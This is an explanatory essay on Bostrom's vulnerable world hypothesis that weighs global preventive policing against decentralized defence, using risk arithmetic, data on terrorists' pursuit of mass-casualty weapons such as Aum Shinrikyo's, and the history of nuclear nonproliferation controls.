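# The vulnerable world hypothesis: global preventive policing or decentralized defence

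## The hypothesis and the two responses to it

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that civilization may sooner or later invent something that destroys it by default. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in a 2019 article of the same name in *Global Policy*, where he argued that only far stronger policing and global governance would give general protection against such inventions. Others share his worry but dislike his remedy. The two sides disagree about what the world would need if a technology let almost anyone kill millions of people. One response is a global police able to stop every attempt before it succeeded, and the other is better defences, so that most attempts failed or did limited harm.

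### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. He also points out that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. The nearest historical cases involve other people's inventions. Bostrom suggests that the European technologies of ocean travel and conquest amounted to a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

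Loosely put, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Both "devastation" and "semi-anarchic default condition" have stipulated meanings, and the strength of the claim depends on them.

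Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts longer than a decade. Today, 15 per cent would be more than 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is over double the toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the bar below extinction because he wanted to mark the point at which a disaster outweighs reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He supposes that someone who distrusts government surveillance would still accept a great deal more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

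The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is. States in it have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough, or step in fast enough, to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. For example, murders still happen even though states try hard to prevent them.

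Global governance is also limited, because no reliable mechanism makes states solve shared problems when vital security interests are at stake. Bostrom cites the Cold War as evidence. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could annihilate them, yet decades of effort produced only modest disarmament.

The remaining feature is diversity of motive. Many people and states pursue money, power, status and comfort, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Because the prospect of punishment does not deter them, he strongly emphasizes stopping acts beforehand.

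### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways in which a technology could bring devastation by who does the damage and why.

- Type-1, easy destruction: a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would devastate civilization with it. His main example is an imaginary atomic bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.
- Type-2a, bad incentives for the powerful: a few states can do enormous damage and have reason to do it. Imagine a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track. Whichever side fired first could destroy the other's weapons and escape retaliation, so fear alone might push either side to fire.
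- Type-2b, many small harms: a great many actors each gain from doing something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, ordinary driving and manufacturing might have led to 15 or 20 degrees of warming.
- Type-0, hidden accident: well-meaning people use a technology whose danger they have overlooked, such as a physics experiment that starts turning ordinary matter into an exotic form and consumes the planet. Analysis puts the chance of that at practically nothing, but analysis can contain mistakes. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons; they had misjudged one isotope of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15.

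The debate over preventive policing and decentralized defence is mostly about Type-1 vulnerabilities, because watching everyone matters most where anyone could be the attacker. Governments can penalize polluters after the fact, and it does little harm if a few escape punishment. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could even make things worse between rival states, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

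Whether a technology counts as Type-1 depends on both how easy it is to use and how destructive it is. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working for a year. If they make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive and the world might not count as vulnerable. If they make a pathogen that kills billions in a single release, only one such group has to succeed, and he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years.

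Expected deaths are roughly N × e × r × d, where N is the number of people alive, e the share of them able to use the technology, r the share of those who would, and d the deaths from one attack. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attack whatever the deterrent. With r at one in a million, N at 8 billion and d at one million (the population of a large city), some 8,000 people would use the weapon if everybody could build it. Only 1,200 attacks would kill 15 per cent of the world's population, which is his threshold, so it would be reached once 15 per cent of people had the ability. The estimate is crude, because attackers would often choose the same cities and ordinary police would catch some of them. In these terms, prevention, which means stopping dangerous acts or inventions before they happen, lowers the number of attacks, while armour lowers the deaths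 per attack.

### Bostrom's routes to safety

A vulnerable world need not be a doomed one. Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize it:

1. Restrict technological development, so that nobody draws the black ball.
2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer contains such a wide range of them.
3. Build preventive policing good enough to stop practically any individual or small group from carrying out a gravely illegal act.
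4. Build global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons to cheat or stay out.

Bostrom considers a general halt to invention hardly realistic. If it worked, it would leave humanity permanently stagnant, which he counts as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

Bostrom argues against relying on better motives because halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of willing attackers, would reduce the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such attackers a future technology would need to devastate civilization. It might need one, ten or many thousands, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between half the residual's present size and its full size. That range is a factor of two, or about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty covers three to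 six powers of ten, this range contains between 5 and 10 per cent of the cases.

Bostrom applies this reasoning only to motives, but it also holds for partial policing and partial defence. Police who stop half of all attackers, or armour that halves the deaths from each attack, would reduce the risk by the same 5 to 10 per cent wherever harm simply adds up from one attack to the next. To matter much, either response has to cut the damage by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

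Bostrom does recommend a milder form of restriction, which both camps accept. Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives first. The order can matter even if every possible technology will eventually arrive. He would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper and more compact process would remove a barrier to making bombs, and he would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This approach requires some way to predict a ball's colour before drawing it from the urn, so Bostrom suggests imagining that the balls also differ in texture, which gives a clue to their colour.

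Bostrom argues that differential development gains time but does not solve a danger that persists because protection is much harder to build than the weapon, or because destruction keeps its advantage even once technology is fully developed. For those cases he sees no general solution except policing and global governance. Some dangers would need both, because a single state that refused to police its own territory could expose everyone else. As far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a rescue scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency.

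### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident on present evidence that it is false. He does not conclude that surveillance of everyone, or a world government, would be desirable all things considered. He grants that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He treats the hypothesis as one reason in favour of these powers, whose strength is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, and leaves the overall weighing to others. He would begin with partial measures such as background checks in certain laboratories, and he also lists better air filters.

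In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) doubts that any ordinary test could settle whether the hypothesis is true. It covers all possible future technologies, and it matters most before anyone has invented one that would devastate civilization. Inventing a cheap way to end the world would refute the optimists, but it would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen calls the optimistic view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that civilization is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable, even if it stays semi-anarchic. Because this hypothesis concerns extinction and Bostrom's concerns devastation, both could be true, and Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between them.

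Nielsen himself argues for caution because nature has hidden such things before. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, predicted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. Once they knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the sands alight, and the burning magnesium would release more oxygen from the air as it spread. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows that a world can be vulnerable without its inhabitants suspecting it, but it falls short of evidence that ours is.

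A common reply is that if ruin were easy, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen accepts this only for things likely to arise by chance. Matter can be arranged in so many ways that almost none of them have occurred by accident in billions of years, whereas a person who understands the subject can search in the right place.

### Armour

The alternative to prevention is to build better defences, since the harm a weapon does depends on how well its targets are protected. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is far less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws. Hardening means making targets harder to damage and quicker to recover, so that attacks fail or do limited harm. Distributed detection means using many independent sensors or observers to spot an attack early, without one central watcher. Both aim to shift the offence-defence balance,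 which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent on attack. If it takes a hundred pounds to offset one pound of attack, defence is a losing strategy however well people build it. If the ratio is reversed, a world with weak police can still be safe.

In his essay *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, imagines hardening and distributed detection working together. In his scenario, set in 2042, a virus with the potential to be several times worse than Covid reaches a city where most buildings already filter their air. Residents carry pocket air testers, and a software update lets the devices detect the virus within about a day of its sequencing. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive. That is enough to bring the number of people each patient infects below one, and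 the outbreak ends within two months. The mechanism is sound. Partial measures can work against a virus because infections multiply, so a moderate cut in transmission can decide whether an epidemic grows or dies out, whereas bombs have no such threshold.

Bostrom's scheme allows for defence. He writes that a period of vulnerability ends once protection against the weapon becomes reasonably affordable. If the protection is ready before the weapon, the technology was never a black ball, and civilization can keep its semi-anarchic condition. The two camps therefore disagree less about logic than about the facts of particular technologies: whether a defence is possible, what it costs, and whether it can be ready in time. Nielsen observes that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved the problem of who pays for safety, because it is largely a public good and markets supply too little of it.

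Bostrom remains the main theorist of prevention. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* discusses a similar approach to AI, a 2026 plan from the forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo to slow the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Mowshowitz reports that the loudest objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so the plan's drawbacks are not justified. Buterin is the leading advocate of decentralized defence, and set out his programme of defensive acceleration in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The start-up investor Entrepreneur First has built a programme around the idea. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin, it offers a 12-week stipend in return for an option to invest $250,000 in the resulting company. Buterin objects to central control on the grounds that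 the centre is often itself the source of danger. He maintains this view in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), which rejects the idea that well-meaning AI companies should race to build dangerous systems first so as to have time to make them safe. Nielsen's position is between the two. He shares the horror of a surveillance state, but asks whether people could design a system of surveillance with strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and leave everyone at least as free as they are today.

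## Easy nuclear weapons: why Bostrom thinks defence can fail

Bostrom's argument for policing starts from an imaginary history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In the real history, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report on 12 September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of drawing useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough.

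### Secrecy, a ban, confiscation

In Bostrom's imaginary case, Szilard realises that nobody else must learn how easily nuclear weapons can be made, but that other physicists are bound to work it out. He can ask those most likely to do so to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the knowledge he wants to contain. The real Szilard had some success when he asked colleagues to withhold results on fission, though some wanted to publish and others regarded openness as sacred. In the imaginary case, even complete secrecy would only delay the discovery, because physics would keep advancing until any inventive science student could find the method.

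So Szilard wins over Albert Einstein, as he really did, and together they write to President Roosevelt. In reality the government responded by building the bomb, but in this scenario it has to stop everybody from building one, so it tries to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Officials cannot say why without giving the secret away. Suppose that Roosevelt still finds the political support and the Supreme Court lets the ban stand. Universities shut their physics departments, and the expelled students and lecturers wonder what the authorities are afraid of. Some of them work it out and tell their friends, if only to show that they know. Somebody who thinks the ban is wrong publishes the secret. Spies and careless employees leak it from the government's own laboratories, and scientists abroad discover it independently.

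The leak follows from what Bostrom and two colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If each of many people can release a secret alone, the chance that one of them will do so approaches certainty as their number grows, even when nearly all of them think it is unwise. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge by the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy let the nuclear establishment carry on as usual.

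Once the method is public, the government can only try to control the materials. The destruction of a few cities would probably create the political will to ban them, but no modern society can do without metal. Police could confiscate window panes and close glass factories, but broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists, people with a grudge and the curious to destroy many cities. In his scenario, the survivors abandon the remaining cities and live without glass or electricity. The authorities use paid informants and police raids, and execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials.

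Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, countries split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, until nobody can assemble another bomb from the scrap. People would remember how to make one, so the danger would return as soon as they relearned how to make sheet glass and generators.

In Bostrom's scenario, the only protection people find is to leave the cities. This is a kind of hardening, since a bomb kills fewer people where fewer live, but it gives up most of what a defence is meant to preserve. Bostrom assumes, rather than proves, that no good defence against the weapon exists, and shows how badly things would then go.

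### Deterrence, censorship and limits on access

Bostrom thinks ordinary security measures are useful against particular threats but unreliable as general protection. Deterrence makes sense against people who want to stay alive and out of prison, but it would not stop the apocalyptic residual even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator.

Censorship has a poor record in science. States mostly classify military and intelligence secrets, and have few ways to stop a scientific idea from spreading. The American Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies keep an invention secret, but it does not bind an inventor who never applies for a patent. In the 1970s and 1980s, several American agencies tried and failed to block the publication of strong encryption methods. Scientists' public argument over whether to publish certain results on avian flu may have drawn more attention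 to them than quiet publication would have. Bostrom concedes that this record could mislead, since completely successful suppression would leave no public trace. But censorship cannot prevent somebody else from making the same discovery.

Limits on access work well when a weapon depends on something scarce, as real nuclear weapons do, but fail when the ingredients are used throughout the economy or everyone already has them by the time someone discovers the dangerous use. Uneven enforcement also weakens such limits. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its vetting of laboratory staff who handle dangerous pathogens, but no global system exists, so a would-be attacker can look for a country with laxer rules. The rules also focus on physical samples, although Bostrom thinks information and technique are increasingly the greater worry.

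Changing people's motives could help in the first years of a technology that only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use, though Bostrom considers it a weak remedy in general. Careful screening of a few thousand people during those years could noticeably lower the risk and leave time to prepare a more durable remedy before the technique becomes easy.

### The arithmetic of many actors

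The reason such measures give out is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose that n people are able to carry out an attack, and that each of them does so in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one particular person refrains is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one attack in the year is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, this gives:

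| People able to attack | Chance of at least one attack in a year | Time until an attack is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 per cent | 69 years |
| 100,000 | 10 per cent | 7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63 per cent | 8 months |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9 per cent | 25 days |

Nobody in the population becomes any more wicked from one row to the next. All that changes is how many people have the means.

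On these figures, a million able people would produce about one attack a year. That would end civilization if the weapon were a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. If it were a bomb that destroys a city, the world would suffer terribly but carry on, and it would take about a billion able people to produce a thousand such attacks a year. Bostrom distinguishes "moderately easy nukes" from "moderately easy bio-doom" for this reason, because the more damage a single attack does, the harder the weapon can be to make and still destroy civilization. The bombers would not have to coordinate, but their attacks would not be quite independent, since Bostrom expects the first one to give other people the idea.

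Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual is a share of people, whereas p is a yearly probability. If each of those people acted once in fifty years of adult life, p would be about one in 50 million, and a million able people would produce a 2 per cent chance of attack each year. If they were all waiting for the weapon, most would act soon after it appeared. Small changes in how one reads the guess can therefore change the estimated time to an attack from months to decades.

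John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, carried the same idea further in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018). He asked how long a technological civilization can expect to last, partly to explain why astronomers have found no others. His model has two quantities: E, the number of people, groups or states that control some means of ending civilization, and P, the probability that each of them uses it in a given year. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y). For small P, the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

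Bostrom makes severe assumptions: every weapon works, the first use ends civilization, everyone acts independently with the same probability, and neither E, the number of people able to use such a weapon, nor P, the annual probability that each does, changes over time. He puts E at about two for the present world, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median survival of a thousand years or more then requires P to be no higher than 0.00035 for each leader.

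Biotechnology could raise E enormously. Sotos searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for work on "genetic techniques" from 2008 to 2015. He found 585,004 publications with more than 1.5 million different author names, nearly 180,000 of which appeared on five or more papers. He treats these people as a pool of skill, though he grants that far fewer of them were engineering organisms. If a new technique gave 10,000 people the means to end civilization and P were one in ten million, there would be a 1 per cent chance of losing civilization within about ten years. If all 180,000 frequent authors had the means, the median survival at the same P would be about 39 years. These figures assume that E stays constant. If it rises by 1 per cent a year, a median survival of 600 years falls to about 190.

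Sotos worries most about a future in which hospitals employ perhaps a million people to write genetic treatments for individual patients and package them in viruses. If E were a million, P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk to 1 per cent over ten years, which he thinks may be impossible "given human nature".

These survival times assume that a civilization-ending technique exists and has spread, and the number of authors on PubMed is no evidence that such a technique exists. The model also treats P as known. Sotos argues that letting P vary around an average would only shorten the survival time. He is right if P varies between individuals, since one person certain to attack is enough to end civilization. But we are more uncertain about how likely people in general are to attack. Suppose a million people have the means, and P is equally likely to be one in a million for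 all of them or one in a billion for all of them. The chance of surviving ten years is then about one half, because the world is probably safe if the lower figure is true. Putting the average of the two figures into the formula gives less than 1 per cent. The model is better at showing how quickly the danger grows with the number of able people than at predicting when a catastrophe would happen.

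### When a vulnerability closes

All of these calculations assume that the danger persists. Bostrom says it could end if affordable protection became available, or if technology regressed so far that nobody could make the bombs. Even regress might not be enough if people still had finished weapons. Bostrom suspects that technology to protect against nuclear weapons may be impossible. If so, the world stays vulnerable permanently unless technology regresses.

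The time before a defence exists matters as much as the number of people able to attack. If n people each have a chance p of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack over T years is 1 − (1 − p)^(n × T), so ten years of exposure for 10,000 people carry the same risk as one year for 100,000. Screening, secrecy and deterrence lower n or p, while inventing a defence sooner lowers T. Suppose a million people have the means and p is one in a million. Halving p then extends the time before an attack becomes more likely than not from about eight months to about seventeen. That helps a great deal if the defence is a year away and hardly at all if it is a century away, so the two sides of this debate can disagree about whether the same partial measure is worthwhile.

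Sotos gives several reasons to expect a long window of vulnerability, at least in biology. An attacker who meets a defence can change the attack. If life has a million weaknesses and each takes a year to protect, people remain exposed for a million years. Some defences may be impossible in principle. Every known organism changes the activity of its genes in response to its surroundings, and a defence that required switching this off looks unobtainable. Defences also take time to deploy. Unless people have been vaccinated beforehand, doctors have to detect an outbreak, identify the agent, and then develop, test, make and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. An attack on essential infrastructure could also bring a civilization down without killing many people directly.

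Sotos also argues that somebody has to decide in time to switch the defences on, and that an attacker can target the process by which a society makes that decision. He considers a decentralized alternative, in which everyone is given the countermeasure and decides for themselves when to take it. He thinks this would need more trust in the population than any government has so far developed.

These arguments are strong against defences designed for one particular agent but weaker against general barriers. A building's air filter does not depend on identifying a virus to remove it, so an attacker gains little by altering the virus. Sotos himself calls developing defences a straightforward, though challenging, way to reduce E, and he wants more spending on them alongside new medical techniques. Nuclear explosions are harder to defend against because there is no comparably cheap general barrier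 against a blast.

### Does any known technology fit?

When Bostrom published his article in 2019, nine states had nuclear weapons, and he knew of no evidence that any non-state group had ever had one. Malicious hacking is far easier than getting a nuclear weapon, and hackers show many of the motives he lists: extortion, ideology, curiosity. Some have shut down a city's services and demanded money to restore them. But hacking does much less damage than a nuclear weapon, and Bostrom thinks far fewer people would be willing to use one than to hack.

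Real nuclear weapons come uncomfortably close to Bostrom's easy ones in cost. Nielsen works out that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion is worth only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The American B83 bomb cost even less per kilotonne, about $8,000 in 2023 dollars including research and testing. Design is also a smaller obstacle than one might hope. Ted Taylor, whom Nielsen calls America's pre-eminent designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a crude bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it, though it still required plutonium. Such bombs stay out of private hands mainly because fissile material is hard to get, which is a fact about physics and industry that nobody chose.

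Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis and Bostrom's hypothesis differ on whether some other technology lacks such an obstacle. Nielsen suggests that somebody could check his example of the planet with magnesium sands in detail, first by calculation and then by small experiments, which would pose no large-scale danger on Earth. Bostrom's hypothesis has no such safe test, because the most direct way to prove that a recipe for ruin exists is to find it. Nielsen admits that, as a scientist, he is drawn to the puzzle, but he thinks people ought to resist it.

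Nielsen first thought that the existence of such recipes depended on physics and the general level of technology. He now thinks it also depends on accidents of history. Whether a given microbe can cause a pandemic, for example, depends partly on which antibodies people can already make. This gives some support to those who favour defence, because people can change some of these historical conditions. It also means that studying the laws of nature alone cannot settle whether such recipes exist. Nielsen suspects that people's opinions on the question depend largely on their professions, because physicists and chemists have more experience than economists of seeing simple rules produce shocking results.

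The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that the world has been getting more vulnerable. Many people in the technology industry say that guns, bombs, poisons, germs and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but Hanson has not seen a data series that shows this trend for any of those harms. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a lone person could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's colleagues, who found that an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons rises ever more steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

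This is a good answer to anyone who says that the danger has been rising steadily, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose claim is about a single future discovery and does not depend on any earlier trend. No one could have predicted the Hiroshima bomb from a chart of the power of explosives up to 1944.

Hanson's other objection is to reasoning from very unlikely and very extreme scenarios, which he fears will produce bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Extreme scenarios exist on both sides, and it is hard to weigh a catastrophe that more government would prevent against one that it would cause. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* he describes a catastrophe of the second kind, a competent world government with the wrong values. Bostrom mentions such dangers only briefly because he considers them already well known. Hanson replies that new reasons to fear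 strong government are as worth looking for as new reasons to want it.

### How many people want mass death?

The calculation depends on how many people would be willing to cause mass destruction, and the best-known example of such willingness is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Shoko Asahara founded it in 1984 and prophesied an imminent apocalypse that only true believers would survive. According to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025), he chose doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's leading universities as his closest aides, and paid for land and equipment with income from donations, yoga classes and health-food businesses. At its peak the cult claimed more than 10,000 followers in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere. Its scientists made the nerve agents sarin and VX, and on 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people.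 A 14th victim died in 2020. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* puts the injured at more than 5,800, counting those who received official benefits.

Aum killed 27 people in more than a dozen attacks. Asahara hoped to hasten Armageddon and overthrow the government. The cult also tried to make biological weapons, and Philipp Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls this the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet uncovered. Repeated failures did not deter its leaders.

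Aum is good evidence for Bostrom's claim that some groups want to cause a catastrophe, and also for his critics' claim that such groups find it hard to do so. The cult was large, rich and educated, yet it killed fewer people than many conventional bombings have. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed former leaders of the cult with several colleagues for a report published by the think tank CNAS (2011). He compares dealing with such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are empty and some are loaded.

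Aum did not start a trend. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American politicians and political scientists had predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. In *Foundational Datasets*, Markus Binder (2025) reports that his team at the University of Maryland counted 593 events worldwide between 1990 and mid-2024 in which terrorists or other violent groups pursued or used such weapons, including failed and abandoned plots. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, which are known to have killed 546 people. More than four-fifths of the attacks used chemicals, and 28 used biological agents. Only 3 per cent of all events involved an attempt to get nuclear material. The number of events has generally fallen since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten.

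Most of these people had little relevant skill. The team also kept records on 541 individuals, a third of whom had acted purely as criminals. It knows the schooling of only 148 of them, and 54 of those had some postgraduate education. But in the whole collection, only 12 individuals carried out plots that killed five or more people. They killed 203 people in total, all from criminal rather than political motives, and only one of the 12 was known to have an advanced education. This is roughly what we would expect from Kelly's claim about lone killers.

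The 593 events come to about 17 a year, or two or three a year for every billion people alive. If a million people had a civilization-ending weapon and used it at that rate, the chance of disaster would be about one in 400 each year, and civilization would have even odds of lasting nearly three centuries. That risk is much lower than the 63 per cent in the table, but still alarming. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, but it is probably too high because most of the plotters were not trying to kill millions, and at least 43 per cent of the attacks took place during an insurgency, where the attackers had military aims.

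Would-be destroyers also differ in what they want. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists fanatics who believe that the world must perish to be saved, extreme environmentalists who might want humanity gone to protect the biosphere, and people like school shooters who want to kill as many as they can before they die. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* groups such people by whether they aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilization, set off a global war, or cause extinction. Aum's believers expected to survive, so a pathogen that spared nobody would not have served their purpose. Because a weapon that attracts one group may be useless to another, fewer people would be willing to use any particular weapon than the total number of would-be destroyers.

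The figure could also be much too low. The Maryland team relied on public sources, which are far better in the United States than in most countries. More importantly, it counted people who chose weapons that are difficult to make and rarely work well. Of the 32 plots that are known to have been abandoned, 12 led to a later plot with conventional weapons. Those plotters still wanted to kill and switched to something easier. A weapon that was both easy to make and enormously destructive might attract many people who now use guns and ordinary bombs.

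## Controls on real nuclear weapons

The treaties, inspections and trade rules that limit the spread of real nuclear weapons are the closest thing the world has to Bostrom's global prevention. Officials watch the few materials that every nuclear weapon requires, so they don't have to watch the billions of people who might want a bomb. These materials are a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine or supplier that a dangerous activity cannot do without and that officials can watch. The easy bomb in Bostrom's story has no chokepoint.

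### Why the material is easier to watch than people

A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one weapon.

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and weapon designers usually want about 90 per cent. Enriching enough for one bomb takes some six tonnes of natural uranium and about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The centrifuges that Iran first installed each do a little less than one unit a year, so a plant would need nearly 6,000 of them to make one bomb's worth in a year. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and workers have to extract it behind heavy shielding from intensely radioactive spent fuel. North Korea's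 small reactor at Yongbyon makes about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that these stages produce detectable emissions or need large buildings, whereas the final assembly of a weapon needs only a small laboratory. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material, and have little to detect once a state has enough of it. Most of the enrichment work also comes early. Enriching uranium from 60 per cent to weapons grade takes only about 1 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade from natural uranium.

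### Promises, inspections and trade rules

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised not to help others get one and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire one, and the treaty confirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

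Members without weapons declare their nuclear material and sites to the IAEA. Its inspectors check the declarations by visiting the sites, measuring the material, reading the operating records, and leaving seals and cameras behind. This method is weak because it covers only what the state declares. In 1991 Iraq was found to have a large secret programme that the inspectors had mostly missed. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access in states that accept it. Allison and Herzog add that some governments share intelligence from spy satellites and intercepted communications.

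Export controls cover equipment that can be used to make nuclear weapons. After India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on lists of goods that need special permission to export. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan evaded such rules for years and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

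The IAEA has no police. If a state refuses to cooperate, the agency's 35-nation board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The system depends on each state to guard its own stocks against individuals and terrorists.

### The record

In 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine do today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

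It is hard to say how much of this the controls achieved. Many governments never wanted a bomb. Kennedy also had reason to stress the danger, because he was arguing for a test ban. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to abandon their programmes, and a treaty without a powerful state behind it might have done much less.

IAEA inspections are cheap. In the early 2020s the agency spent about €150 million a year from its regular budget on verification, or about two cents per person worldwide, and covered roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations. This excludes government spending on guards, customs and intelligence, which is surely much larger.

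Thefts of nuclear material are more worrying than the absence of a terrorist bomb suggests, partly because nobody knows how many go undetected. Between 1993 and the end of 2023, states reported more than 4,200 incidents to the IAEA's database of lost, stolen or misused nuclear and radioactive material. About 350 of them involved confirmed or probable trafficking or malicious use. Most involved material that is useless for a nuclear explosion, but a few involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a plant in Podolsk near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, in amounts small enough to pass as normal losses. Police caught him by chance when he was with acquaintances they suspected of stealing batteries.

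### The Baruch Plan

Governments at first considered a far stronger system. In March 1946 an American committee whose leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer argued that inspection alone would fail if states kept their own enrichment plants, because a government could use them to make weapons whenever it chose. The committee wanted an international authority to own or run every dangerous stage, beginning with the uranium mines. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations, adding that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

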